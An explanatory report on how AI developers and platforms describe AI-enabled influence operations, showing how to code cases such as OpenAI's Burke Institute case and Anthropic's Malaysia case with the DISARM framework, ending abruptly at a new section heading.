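# Sharing reports of AI-enabled influence operations with the DISARM vocabulary

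## Influence operations, who sees them, and what DISARM is

An influence operation is a coordinated, deceptive attempt to shift public opinion or a political outcome while hiding who is behind it. For example, a ministry might pay a marketing firm to run hundreds of fake accounts before a neighbouring country's election, or a consultancy might set up a fake local news site to damage a client's rival. A state broadcaster that argues for its government's policy under its own name is not running an influence operation, however slanted its programmes, because viewers can tell who is speaking. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, uses almost the same definition in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), but also includes operators who hide their intentions.

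European institutions mostly use a narrower term, foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI), for manipulative, intentional and coordinated behaviour by foreign actors or their proxies. A party that uses fake accounts against its domestic rivals is running an influence operation, but its behaviour isn't FIMI. The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, investigates FIMI and publishes yearly reports on it. The EEAS defines FIMI in part as "a mostly non-illegal pattern of behavior" that threatens or could harm values, procedures and political processes, as quoted in *LLM-based Detection of Manipulative Political Narratives* (2026).

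Opening an account under a pen name, translating an article and buying an advertisement are legal in most places, and none of these acts reveals an operation by itself, so analysts look for a pattern. According to *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026), FIMI analysis focuses more on behaviour, coordination and concealment than on whether a single message is true. *Influence Operations in Social Networks* (Pastor-Galindo, Nespoli and colleagues, 2025) cites 750 cases, aimed at 53 countries, that the EEAS detected between December 2022 and November 2023. This figure includes only the cases investigators found, and more investigators would presumably find more.

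### What an AI developer sees and what a platform sees

An influence operation that uses AI relies on at least two kinds of company. An AI developer trains and serves the model, and the output appears on a platform, meaning a social media, video or messaging service.

In an invented example, a small agency accepts a contract to turn voters in a neighbouring country against a planned railway. Two employees sign up with an AI developer through a VPN, which hides the country they connect from. Each morning they paste in a short brief in their own language and ask for forty comments in the voters' language, some written as a farmer and others as a pensioner. They also tell the model to take out anything that sounds foreign. They post the comments from sixty fake Facebook profiles and a Telegram channel. Many of the comments link to a news site about the railway, whose articles a freelancer writes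 by hand.

The developer has the prompts, the outputs and account data such as email addresses, payment details and times of use. From these, its investigators can tell that forty personas presented as unrelated people came from one brief, and they may find the client's name if somebody carelessly pasted in a brief that included it. Their records don't show which comments the agency posted, under what names, or whether anybody read them. They also have no record of the freelancer's articles, which never pass through the model.

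Facebook's owner, Meta, has some of the rest. Its staff can see the sixty profiles, notice that most were created in the same week and share a handful of devices, and count the views. They can't see the brief. They may suspect that a model wrote the comments but may not be able to tell from the text alone, and the Telegram channel is outside their service.

OpenAI's case from August 2026 divides in a similar way. The company banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Russia. The operators wrote their prompts in Russian, asked mostly for comments in English, and told the model to hide any linguistic clue that they were Russian. The comments promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" that claimed an address in Israel. OpenAI could learn this largely from its own records. But its models had not generated the articles on the institute's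 website, so its investigators had to read the site as any outsider would. They checked 36 articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. They also found traces of a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences, but could not determine how those people were related to the operators in Russia.

The developer's half of the evidence can also explain the rest. Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025) quotes OpenAI on a case in which the company could connect a set of tweets with a set of web articles only because it saw how the operators used AI.

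A developer can see some of an operation's activity on the platforms for itself. In the Burke case, OpenAI found the operation's posts on five services and noted how few views they got, which took no special access. But the sign-in records that tie one fake profile to another stay with the platform. The developer's own evidence may also be incomplete, since operators can spread their work over several companies' models, as a Chinese operator did in a case from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026). Somebody has to combine the evidence, and this goes a lot faster when the developer and the platform use the same name for the same behaviour.

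### From AMITT to DISARM

DISARM, short for Disinformation Analysis and Risk Management, is an open list of such names, each with a code. It grew out of work SJ Terp began in 2017 to adapt information security tools for use against disinformation. At the time, the media, the military and the advertising trade each used different words for the parts of a disinformation campaign, according to the DISARM Foundation's *DISARM Disinformation TTP (Tactics, Techniques and Procedures) Framework*.

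Security specialists had already dealt with a similar problem. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, publishes ATT&CK, a catalogue of what cyberattackers do. It lists tactics, the attacker's goals at a given point, and techniques, the ways of reaching them. A bank and a hospital that suffer the same kind of break-in can cite the same ATT&CK code, so each knows what the other means. Terp and Pablo Breuer borrowed this design, working with the "Misinfosec" working group of the Credibility Coalition, a network that works on standards for trustworthy information. The group started its list in December 2018, and the maintainers recall that Terp and Breuer refined it through debate. It came out in 2019 as AMITT, for Adversarial Misinformation Influence Tactics & Techniques.

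AMITT then split into two versions. CogSecCollab, a non-profit that grew out of the working group, maintained the original, used it during the Covid-19 pandemic and tried it out with NATO and EU disinformation units. Meanwhile, MITRE and Florida International University made their own version, SP!CE. In 2022 the teams merged the two versions under the name DISARM. The DISARM Foundation, which maintains the merged version, was created in late 2021, according to its *A brief history of DISARM*.

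The merger left more than one list in use. MITRE still owns SP!CE as a separate branch with added scoring functions, and the US Department of Defense uses it, as Pastor-Galindo and colleagues note. DISARM's licence also lets anyone copy the framework and change it. The UK-based DISARM Foundation decides on major changes to the master version and takes suggestions for minor ones from anybody. Its *About us* describes a governance board through which the community would agree on which users' changes to add to the master. This openness is probably a large part of why so many groups adopted DISARM, but it also means that two organisations using DISARM can have somewhat different lists.

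### Phases, tactics and techniques

The main part of DISARM is the Red Framework, which covers the behaviour of the people who run operations. Version 1.6.1 sorts that behaviour into three layers: four phases, 16 tactics and 391 techniques (103 main techniques and 288 more specific sub-techniques). These counts come from *Disinformation Analysis and Risk Management (DISARM)*, a guide by the research group Debunk.org, which codes its own investigations with the framework.

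| Phase | What the operator does | Tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Decides on the desired outcome and how to reach it | TA01 Plan Strategy; TA02 Plan Objectives; TA13 Target Audience Analysis |
| Prepare | Builds up the people, networks, channels and content | TA14 Develop Narratives; TA06 Develop Content; TA15 Establish Assets; TA16 Establish Legitimacy; TA05 Microtarget; TA07 Select Channels and Affordances |
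| Execute | Runs the action from first exposure to wrap-up | TA08 Conduct Pump Priming; TA09 Deliver Content; TA17 Maximise Exposure; TA18 Drive Online Harms; TA10 Drive Offline Activity; TA11 Persist in the Information Environment |
| Assess | Evaluates how well it worked | TA12 Assess Effectiveness |

In these names, "pump priming" means releasing content on a small scale before the main push, and "affordances" are the features a platform offers, such as groups or live video. The tactic numbers don't follow the order of an operation, and TA03 and TA04 are missing, presumably because the maintainers retired some tactics and gave new ones the next free number.

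A tactic is a goal that an operator pursues at one stage, and a technique is a concrete action that serves it. *DISARM Objects* adds that a technique can belong to more than one tactic, because operators may do the same thing for different reasons. The phases matter less; the maintainers write that they created them "so we could check we didn't miss anything", and an analyst can also use them as a checklist.

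The table also shows roughly who can fill in each phase. An AI developer will mostly have evidence for Prepare, where the writing and translating happen, and a platform will mostly have evidence for Execute. Outsiders rarely see Plan or Assess unless the operators also use a model for that work. One of the operators in the Burke case repeatedly asked ChatGPT for Russian-language summaries of recent activity in a group of Telegram channels. The operator may have been checking results, but could as easily have needed the summaries because they didn't read German.

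In the code T0085.001, the T stands for technique, and T0085 is Develop Text-Based Content. The digits after the decimal point identify a sub-technique, Develop AI-Generated Text. The code doesn't include the tactic, so a reader has to look it up. The DISARM Foundation's *Technique T0085.001* lists the sub-technique under the tactic TA06 Develop Content. It also refers readers to T0085.008 Machine Translated Text for cases where AI translated a text. In the railway example, the forty comments would get T0085.001. If the agency had also used the model to translate the freelancer's articles into the neighbours' language, those would get T0085.008.

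Analysts in Vilnius and Madrid who write T0085.001 mean the same thing, whatever language their reports are in. According to the DISARM Foundation's *DISARM Framework*, World Health Organization teams working against anti-vaccination campaigns across Europe matched what they saw to numbered techniques, so they did not have to translate each other's descriptions.

DISARM codes also let analysts count techniques across many campaigns without rereading every report. The Institute of Global Politics at Columbia University's SIPA used intelligence reports to tag 81 foreign campaigns against elections and referendums between 2014 and 2024 by hand with DISARM techniques. From those tags, Pastor-Galindo and colleagues picked out seven Execute techniques that depend on social networks, such as posting content or harassing people. They traced each technique back to the preparation it needs and called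 the resulting chain a strategy. Of the 81 campaigns, 80 used at least one of the seven strategies, and 74 of those 80 combined several.

About 97.5% of the campaigns introduced a narrative by posting content, which is almost true by definition for a social media campaign. The finding that 30% tried to discredit, intimidate or silence particular people is more informative, and hard to get any other way. Both figures count only what the writers of the original reports noticed and thought worth recording.

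The latest version of DISARM appears to be 1.6.1, which Debunk.org still gave as the current version on GitHub as of November 2026. The DISARM Foundation released version 1.4 in March 2024, 1.5 that August and 1.6 that November. Some of the changes in 1.4 responded to requests from the EEAS and from VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference. Version 1.6 expanded the list of assets other than content and brought DISARM closer to the Online Operations Kill Chain, a ten-step model that researchers at Meta built to analyse the operations they take down.

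However, a newcomer could easily end up with an older list. The Foundation's introduction to the framework offers one browsing tool that runs on version 1.2 and recommends another for the "latest V1.4". Codes and names change between versions, so a report needs to include the version along with the codes.

### The Blue Framework

DISARM has a second list, the Blue Framework, with 140 countermeasures for people who respond to operations. Each has a code beginning with C and is listed under the earliest tactic where it is likely to be useful. The countermeasures in the DISARM Foundation's *DISARM Blue framework* vary widely, and include C00009 (Educate high profile influencers on best practices), C00131 (Seize and analyse botnet servers) and C00006 (Charge for social media).

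The maintainers of the Blue Framework, DISARM's list of possible responses, "advise caution to anyone using it". Volunteers drew it up at a workshop in 2019 to record every response that anyone had made or might make, so it includes censorship, which they had observed in authoritarian countries. The Foundation has since written a companion guide on the ethics of using the list in a democracy, and plans a replacement based on democratic values. At EU DisinfoLab, a research group in Brussels, Miguel Serrano and Sessa based a map of possible responses on the Blue Framework and filled the framework's gaps themselves. Alliance4Europe, a non-profit that supports the Foundation, publishes a separate catalogue, the *DISRUPT Framework*. Analysts who say they coded a case with DISARM almost always mean the Red Framework.

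### What DISARM leaves out, and ABCDE

Even a complete list of Red codes doesn't identify who ran an operation, because two unrelated groups can use the same techniques. It also doesn't show how many people the operation reached or what effect it had. T0085.001 applies equally to a comment that nobody saw and to one that half a country saw. The Assess phase covers the operators' own efforts to measure their success and has no place for an analyst's estimate of reach or effect.

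Most DISARM codes also don't record whether the content was true. An analyst would use the same codes for the profiles of sixty fake farmers whether the flaw they complain about in the railway plan was real or made up. A few techniques, such as T0023 Distort Facts, do require the analyst to judge the content first, but a code like that records only that somebody distorted something. The analyst has to put the claim and the evidence against it elsewhere in the report.

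These omissions follow from the list's purpose, and they do no harm as long as something else fills the gaps. Many analysts use ABCDE, which stands for actor, behaviour, content, degree and effect. *The EU's Role in Fighting Disinformation* (Pamment, 2020), a working paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, set out these five headings for EU institutions. The first three come from an earlier "ABC" scheme by the researcher Camille François. DISARM fits under behaviour. *From Problematic Content to Manipulative Behaviour* (Kumpas, 2025) describes behaviour as planning, preparation, execution and assessment, which are DISARM's four phases.

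Applied to the railway example, the headings look like this:

| Heading | What it would record | Who has the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The agency and, if anyone can find out, its client | Mostly the developer, from prompts and account data |
| Behaviour | Fake profiles, AI-written comments, a bogus news site, each with its DISARM code | Both, for different techniques |
| Content | The claims about the railway, and whether they are true | The platforms for what went public, the developer for what the agency asked for |
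| Degree | How many people saw the comments, and where | Each platform, for its own service only |
| Effect | Whether anyone changed their mind about the railway | Probably neither |

Debunk.org's investigation of the Sprinter network, a group of pro-Kremlin accounts on X, follows this pattern. Under behaviour, its analysts listed codes for AI-generated posts and for accounts that changed their names and carried on after an apparent suspension. The codes made it easy to see quickly how the network kept going, but they didn't help identify who owned it. For that, the analysts relied on other evidence, mainly that the accounts shared identical content with a Belarusian Telegram channel. In the actor section, they claimed only the "potential involvement of Belarusian state actors".

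## What AI developers publish now, and in what form

AI developers publish a good deal about the influence operations they find, but in prose, without DISARM codes. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers nine influence cases. OpenAI published accounts of two more in June 2026 and another in August. None of these twelve accounts contains a DISARM code. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) also describes Doppelganger, a long-running Russian operation, and Israeli and Iranian networks without using DISARM codes.

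The companies seem willing to use outside standards. OpenAI and Anthropic both rate their cases on the Breakout Scale, a six-category scale of how far an operation spread. In June 2025 OpenAI also published a table that matched the activities in a fake job-applicant scheme to categories from an "LLM ATT&CK Framework". A similar table of DISARM codes would fit fairly easily into a report on an influence operation.

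### How often each company reports

OpenAI reports most often. Until early 2026 it mainly published collections of cases every few months. The February collection, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), covers seven cases: two scams, one attempt to gather information about Americans, and four covert influence operations. Since June the reports have been shorter, each on a single case or theme. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) came out at the end of July, and a report on the Burke Institute case followed in August. *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published in October, covers one Russian and one Iranian case.

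OpenAI also republishes individual cases from its collections. *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), for instance, is a chapter of the October 2025 collection and also has its own web page. Anyone who builds a dataset by counting OpenAI's pages will count that operation twice.

Anthropic published reports in March, August and November 2025, then none until September 2026. The latest report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, from hacking to weapons development. Its first report described a single influence operation, run by a commercial firm.

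Google Threat Intelligence Group publishes a regular series of reports. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) came out in November 2025 as an update to an analysis from that January, and the next edition followed in February 2026. The May edition drew on activity in Google's Gemini models, the group's own research and the break-ins that Google's Mandiant unit investigates for clients. The reports focus mainly on hacking, and Google gives hackers numbered names. Security Affairs' *Google*, a news story on the February edition, quotes a passage about a North Korean group that Google calls UNC2970. The story also mentions groups that use AI to run "information operations", another term for roughly the same thing as influence operations.

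Meta owns platforms and also trains models. Its chapter on misuse of its assistant, Meta AI, covers hacking, such as requests for code that exploits a software flaw. Its chapter on influence operations covers networks on Facebook and Instagram, so Meta is reporting there as a platform owner.

Meta used to report every quarter. Its *Q1 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) described three networks, from China, Iran and Romania, and listed indicators in an appendix. That summer Meta announced a new format. The reports now come out about twice a year and also cover fraud, terrorism and spyware. Their labels can mislead, since the report for the "second half" of 2026 came out in August and mostly covers the first half of the year.

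### The Burke Institute case under OpenAI's four headings

OpenAI's report on the International Burke Institute is a good example because it is short and the company had to combine its own records with what anyone could see online. The report has four headings: actor, AI activity, non-AI activity and impact.

Under "actor", OpenAI places the operators in Russia but names no company or agency behind them. This part also includes an article on Germany from the institute's website, which refers to "the Svetofor coalition". Germans called their coalition of socialists, liberals and greens the traffic-light coalition, after the party colours, and *svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages. An English or German writer would be unlikely to use the word, so the text was probably machine-translated from a Slavic original.

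The "AI activity" part describes how the operators used ChatGPT. They mostly wrote posts promoting the institute's articles, some for accounts with its name and logo and others for accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary people. They also wrote replies to real users of the newsletter service Substack, typically ending with a request to follow the institute. One operator wrote German posts attacking Ukraine, the EU and the German government for a Telegram channel called Lahme Ente ("lame duck"). Another made logos for a dozen Telegram channels about Germany, the USA, France, Poland and Türkiye, including American Observer, which posed as an American outlet.

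"Non-AI activity" is mainly about the website. The site claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts and published a "sovereignty index" that ranked countries in a way that flattered Russia. Almost all the articles that OpenAI checked were copies. One article on migration came from the Migration Policy Institute, which had published it with Kate Hooper among its authors. The Burke Institute credited it to Kate Howell, an Australian food scientist, and used Howell's photograph. OpenAI suspects that the site's operators wanted to look legitimate while hiding where the articles came from. A person or a piece of software may also have confused Hooper with Howell.

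The heading "non-AI" is misleading. OpenAI can establish that its own models didn't write the website's articles, but it thinks a machine translated some of them. An analyst who tagged those articles with T0085.008, the DISARM code for machine-translated text, would be recording an AI technique from the section on non-AI activity. The heading "Activity without our models" would be more accurate.

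Under "impact", OpenAI reports that typical posts got few views and the institute's official accounts had few subscribers. The Telegram channels had larger audiences, with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the operation at the lower end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale.

This account is clear, and its division into AI and non-AI activity helps readers judge which claims rest on records only OpenAI has. But the page has no list of indicators, so a platform's investigator has to gather the channels and accounts from the text, links and screenshots.

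Linked pages can also change after a report is published. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, noted that the institute changed the author of the migration article to Hooper after OpenAI published. The link now leads to a correct byline, and the best evidence of the wrong one is OpenAI's screenshot. OpenAI's sample of articles runs from September 2025, but Quiroz-Gutierrez found nothing published before October on archived copies of the site. The operators may have backdated some articles, or the archive may have missed them. Such discrepancies would be easier to resolve if a report gave both the date on the page and the date when an investigator saw it.

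Reporters have since added evidence that OpenAI didn't have. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a George Washington University professor whom the site listed as an expert, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that she had no association with the institute. Two other listed experts had died before it was founded. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, the site also listed at least three of the Council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of it. The institute replied to *Le Monde* that it was a legitimate think tank, and that other people's use of its name or publications doesn't prove coordination. That last point is fair, but it doesn't explain the copied articles or the experts who never joined.

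OpenAI wrote that some of the 34 copied articles had the wrong author, but Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that all 34 did. This mistake is easier to make with a paragraph of prose than with a report that lists "copied" and "wrongly attributed" as separate entries with their own counts.

### Anthropic's template

Anthropic gives each case a number, such as GTG-54002. GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, the company's label for actors it has seen abusing AI. Each case starts with a summary that includes a Breakout Scale rating, followed by sections titled "key findings", "attack lifecycle and AI usage" and "disruption and mitigations". Most cases also have a table of indicators.

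The GTG-54002 summary describes an account that used Claude, Anthropic's model, to supply about 70 fake local news sites. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other X accounts commented on the output. Anthropic traced the operation to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France that appeared to take whichever political side a customer paid for.

The key findings cover the purpose, the audiences and the possible customers. The operators mainly targeted audiences in the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Anthropic thinks one or more customers may have had a stake in the conflict between Congo and Rwanda, but it couldn't confirm the customers' identities and found no sign that a government directed the work.

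The attack lifecycle part describes the operation roughly in order. The operators registered the web domains within ten weeks in mid-2025 and hosted the sites together. Every prompt specified the same output format, with exact character limits and three or four links to other pages on the site, so that software could publish the result directly. The operators rewrote the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences, added politics to stories that had none, and moved stories to unrelated countries without their context. On 11 September 2025, the sites published nearly identical articles about the Congo–Rwanda conflict within three minutes of each other. The operation published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of the articles drew little visible response.

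Under "disruption and mitigations", Anthropic explains how it found the account and what it did next. This is the most useful part for other companies because Anthropic lists a sample of the fake outlets with their domains and X accounts, offers the full list, and gives an identifier that ties the sites to one operator.

Unlike OpenAI in the Burke case, Anthropic doesn't separate its own model's work from the rest. In the GTG-54002 case, the section on AI usage includes the AI-generated profile photos that many of the commenting accounts had. Claude can't have made them, because it doesn't generate images, as Anthropic notes in its Bangladesh case. So OpenAI's "non-AI activity" and Anthropic's "AI usage" can both include work by another company's AI.

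### The formats side by side

The table covers the influence cases in reports from 2026. It leaves out Google, whose tracker is built around hacking.

| Field | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Irregular, at least four reports between June and October | One report, ten months after the previous one | About twice a year |
| Unit | A cluster of ChatGPT accounts, sometimes a single account | An actor or several related actors, with up to 29 accounts | A network of accounts, Pages and groups that Meta removed |
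| Name | Usually a nickname, such as "Fish Food"; none for the Burke case | A GTG number | Country of origin; a nickname for persistent operations such as Doppelganger |
| Headings | Actor and impact, with others that vary | Key findings; attack lifecycle and AI usage; disruption and mitigations | Mostly running text under a country's name |
| Size and reach | Views and followers where known; Breakout Scale | Accounts, sites and articles where known; Breakout Scale | Accounts removed, followers, advertising spend |
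| Indicators | In text, links and screenshots | Tables for most cases | Files on GitHub, a site for sharing code |
| Terms for techniques | Its own | Its own | Its own, plus the Online Operations Kill Chain |
| DISARM codes | None in the June and August reports | None | None in the Doppelganger, Israeli and Iranian cases |

OpenAI's headings change more than the table shows. The February scam cases use "actor", "behavior", "completions" (what the model produced) and "impact". In June the company replaced "completions" with "platform operations", and in August it dropped "behavior" as well. The October headings include "internal reporting", "planting articles" and "mass commenting", which suit those two cases and probably no others. Human readers will hardly notice these changes, but a program that collects the text under "behavior" would extract nothing from the August report.

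Meta's case studies are the easiest to compare with each other, because they nearly always give the same figures in the same order. In one case, Meta removed 8 Facebook accounts, 24 Pages and 6 Instagram accounts run from France and Spain. About 184,200 accounts followed at least one of the Pages, and the operators spent around $21,400 on advertising. Readers can learn little from these figures about what the operators did, and have to get that from the surrounding text.

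Meta has a vocabulary for behaviour, the Online Operations Kill Chain. In its March 2026 report, Meta used it to organise a case study of an Iranian operation that its systems caught early. The headings include "acquiring assets" and "disguising assets". The report also has a case study of a Pakistani operation and summaries of six other operations.

### Counting techniques across companies

A researcher counting the operations in 2026 that used fake accounts to comment on their own posts and make them look popular would have to look for the tactic under several names. Meta found an Israeli firm doing this with automated accounts and used the operators' own name for it, "Mother-Child". In the Iranian case from March, Meta had called the accounts that post "creators" and those that comment "amplifiers". Anthropic writes of "inauthentic commenting accounts". One of the Chinese operators in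 OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) planned "cross-account interactions", which is probably the same tactic.

A search for any one of these phrases misses the others, so a researcher has to read every case and decide which descriptions match, much as the team at Columbia did when it tagged 81 election campaigns by hand. Another researcher may decide differently. If the companies attached DISARM codes themselves, the people who had seen the evidence would make that decision once.

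The number of operations also depends on what counts as one. Anthropic's report has nine influence cases, but two of them can be split. GTG-24015 consists of four accounts working for different Russian state media desks, which Anthropic also calls four operations, and GTG-34001 consists of three operations at three Iranian institutions. The total is therefore nine or fourteen. A rate such as "a third of operations used fake journalists" would change with that choice, even if everybody agreed on what a fake journalist is.

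The companies also disagree about what counts as an influence operation. The four people in GTG-24015 used Claude to prepare material for outlets such as Sputnik and RT, which are openly Russian. Anthropic includes them partly because they passed claims through a chain of outlets to make the claims seem independently confirmed. Meta's definition requires coordinated accounts under false identities, so one of the four, a caption writer at RT, probably wouldn't qualify. DISARM can't settle this disagreement because its codes describe individual actions, not whether together they amount to an influence operation.

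### Telling whether two reports describe the same operation

Operators who lose access to one model can switch to another. Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's principal investigator, described such a case in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025), a recorded conversation. OpenAI banned an operation in mid-2024 and reported on it that October. The operation's social media accounts stopped posting for about ten weeks, then resumed with text that OpenAI's models hadn't written. A few months later, Anthropic reported that it had caught and banned the same operation, so anyone counting published cases would count it twice. Nimmo could describe the whole sequence because OpenAI had kept monitoring the accounts.

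Even when one company tips off another, the published reports may not let readers connect the cases. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation it calls GTG-54004 after OpenAI told it about a banned user who had returned to ChatGPT. Anthropic doesn't give the name OpenAI used for the earlier activity, so readers can't look it up. In its March report, Meta likewise says it told OpenAI about a Russian network, whose accounts OpenAI then found and removed, but doesn't give the name OpenAI uses for the network.

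A company can keep its own names consistent. OpenAI used "Stop News" in October 2024 and again a year later, when the same operators returned. Anthropic's numbers also seem to follow a system, since the second digit is 4 in all nine influence cases and 0 in the hacking cases. Neither scheme helps readers match names to those in another company's reports unless somebody publishes a list of which names correspond.

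Without such a list, a reader has to compare descriptions, which can be quite similar. The network Meta found in France and Spain targeted France, Congo and six other African countries. LKM Company, also in France, targeted France and Congo too. They are probably separate operations. Meta found signs of freelancers working for Russians, and the network promoted Russian interests, whereas LKM's output on Congo mostly favoured the Congolese government. But this is an inference from two summaries. To check it properly, a reader would need to look for domains or accounts that appear in both Meta's files on GitHub and Anthropic's full list.

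DISARM codes wouldn't replace that check, since any two firms that run fake local news brands would have many codes in common. A match would at most help an investigator decide where to look, and a shared domain is more useful for this purpose than twenty shared techniques.

### Which operations end up in a report

Anthropic states that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. This selection helps readers who want to know what is new, but it is a poor basis for statistics. If five of the nine cases involved fake news sites, that wouldn't show that more than half of the influence operations on Claude do. "Notable" also doesn't mean successful, because Anthropic put the Kenyan operation in the lowest category for reach.

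Developers' reports can't show how common AI is in influence operations, because every case in them involves AI by definition. Meta's reports are better evidence because Meta finds networks by how their accounts behave. It identified some use of generative AI in every network in its August report, from profile photos to automated production of text, images and video. But the report covers only the networks that Meta caught and chose to write up.

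Operations that don't use a company's models may not appear in its reports. OpenAI's February report includes an exception. A person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an operation against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same person later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the operation had gone ahead without OpenAI's models. The status reports also described a much larger effort, with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on local machines. If the user had edited them by hand, OpenAI could probably have reported only the refused request.

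## Coding what the operators did

A company doesn't need a new investigation to add DISARM codes to a report. An analyst goes through what the operators did, one action at a time, and looks for the technique that describes it. The steps below mostly follow Debunk.org's guide, *Disinformation Analysis and Risk Management (DISARM)*:

1. Describe the action in plain words, with dates, links and archived copies.
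2. Decide which phase it belongs to, for example whether it happened before any content went out or while the content was spreading.
3. Find the tactic in that phase that matches the operators' goal.
4. Choose the most specific technique under that tactic, but use a sub-technique only if it fits exactly.
5. Put the evidence next to the code, so that another analyst can check it.
6. Record the version of DISARM.

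The plain description comes before the code because the code omits most of the details that made the case recognisable. For example, T0129.009 Remove Post Origins records that somebody hid where a post came from, but not that they took the Chinese broadcaster CGTN's name off an article and passed the article off as Malaysian reporting. A second investigator would need that detail to recognise the same people elsewhere.

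The second step can also send an analyst to the wrong part of the list. The operators in this example removed the broadcaster's name while preparing articles, which suggests the Prepare phase. The analyst looks there and finds T0084.002 Plagiarise Content under TA06 Develop Content. That code is correct, since the operators took the articles without attribution. But they also wanted to hide a state source, and the techniques for hiding things are under TA11 Persist in the Information Environment, in the Execute phase. An analyst who looked only in Prepare would miss T0129.009, so the goal is a better guide than the phase when the two point to different parts of the list.

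### The Malaysia case, coded

The example is Anthropic's case GTG-84005. One account used Claude to build and run a commercial platform for manipulating elections, aimed mainly at voters in Malaysia. Anthropic found clear links to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul that sold access to the platform. The operators presented the platform as a tool for defending against disinformation, but in their own documentation they called it a "military-grade" system for political operations.

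The case suits a demonstration because the operators acted in all four phases. The codes in the table come from DISARM version 1.6.1, and the DISARM Foundation's *DISARM Techniques* defines them.

| What the operators did | Code | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold access to the platform | T0137 Make Money (TA02) | Their documentation; links to BBS | A customer's goal would be political, and none of the sub-techniques covers influence for hire |
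| Profiled voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies | T0072.001 Geographic Segmentation (TA13) | A targeting system built on census data and voter records | Anthropic gives no example of a message meant for one constituency |
| Singled out tensions over race, religion and royalty | T0081.004 Identify Existing Fissures (TA13) | The same system | T0081.003 Identify Existing Prejudices and T0081.006 Identify Wedge Issues fit about as well |
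| Ran about a thousand fake accounts on X | T0146 Account Asset (TA15); T0143.002 Fabricated Persona (TA16) | Account indicators; the operators' dashboards | They may have created the accounts in bulk (T0150.008) or bought them (T0150.006) |
| Tried to keep X from detecting the accounts | T0128 Conceal Information Assets (TA11) | Software that Claude helped to build | No sub-technique fits exactly |
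| Generated artificial views | T0121 Manipulate Platform Algorithm (TA17) | A request for one million views on the prime minister's account | They may have wanted only an impressive number, without any thought of the algorithm |
| Supported the prime minister | T0136.006 Cultivate Support for Ally (TA02) | The same request | The right code depends on who the customer was |
| Set up "Malaysia Pulse", an invented news outlet | T0098.001 Create Inauthentic News Sites (TA16) | A domain registered on 10 May 2026 | T0097.202 News Outlet Persona with T0143.002 would describe the same site |
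| Rewrote real Malaysian news under invented bylines | T0084.002 Plagiarise Content (TA06); T0097.102 Journalist Persona with T0143.002 (TA16) | A program that collected articles and had Claude rewrite them several times | After several rewrites, a reader may not be able to identify the original |
| Removed the names of Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets | T0129.009 Remove Post Origins (TA11) | Articles from TV BRICS, Xinhua, Sputnik/RIA and CGTN | Anthropic doesn't pair any copied article with its original |
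| Wrote dossiers against an opposition politician and civil society groups | T0085.004 Develop Document (TA06); T0135.001 Smear (TA02) | Requests to Claude for successive drafts | Anthropic doesn't mention anyone publishing a dossier |
| Tracked likes and views for each target | T0134.002 Social Media Engagement (TA12) | The dashboards | The figures come from the operators' own tools |

The analyst could also add T0154.001 AI LLM Platform to show that the operators used a language model, though that code records very little about what they used it for.

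An analyst coding the dossiers has to read the techniques' definitions as well as their names. Claude refused some of the operators' requests after it identified one dossier as material for political defamation. T0135.001 Smear fits that dossier better than T0140.001 Defame, which an analyst would find by searching the list for "defamation". Defame is limited to cases where the sole aim is to harm the target, and its definition refers analysts to Smear when the attack serves a larger purpose, as an attack on an opposition politician made with a platform for winning elections clearly does. T0066 Degrade Adversary also covers the use of harmful information about an opponent, and there is no rule for choosing between it and Smear.

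Anthropic writes in its summary that the operators made up the allegations in the dossiers entirely, but in its key findings it writes only that its model looked for corroboration and found none. The second claim is much weaker, since a true allegation about a local politician might have left no trace online. The analyst should put the weaker claim next to the code, T0085.004, which applies either way because it requires only that somebody produced a document.

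For the same reason, the table has no code for posting the dossiers. A developer sees many plans and drafts that the operators may never use, and an analyst could easily code a plan as though they had carried it out. DISARM has no marker for the difference, so the analyst has to write "planned", "drafted" or "published" next to each code.

One finding has no good DISARM code. The firm running the fake accounts was also seeking a contract with Malaysia's national communications regulator, apparently without success. This is worth knowing, but a report that listed only the codes would omit it, so the analyst has to describe it in plain words.

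Other companies can also use the doubts to see what information they could supply. X can probably see when the thousand accounts were created and whether they changed hands, which would decide between T0150.008 and T0150.006. The owner of a copied news site could supply the original articles. If a developer published only the codes it was sure of, these companies would have to work out for themselves which gaps they could fill.

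An analyst could make the table much longer by also coding that X is a microblogging platform (T0151.008), that Malaysia Pulse is a website (T0152.004) and that a website has a domain (T0149.001). These codes are correct, but they would apply to most operations, so they don't help analysts compare cases. A team that includes them will also report far more techniques per case than a team that leaves them out, even if the operators behaved identically. Organisations that want to pool their codes should therefore agree in advance on how much to include.

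### What the EEAS could count

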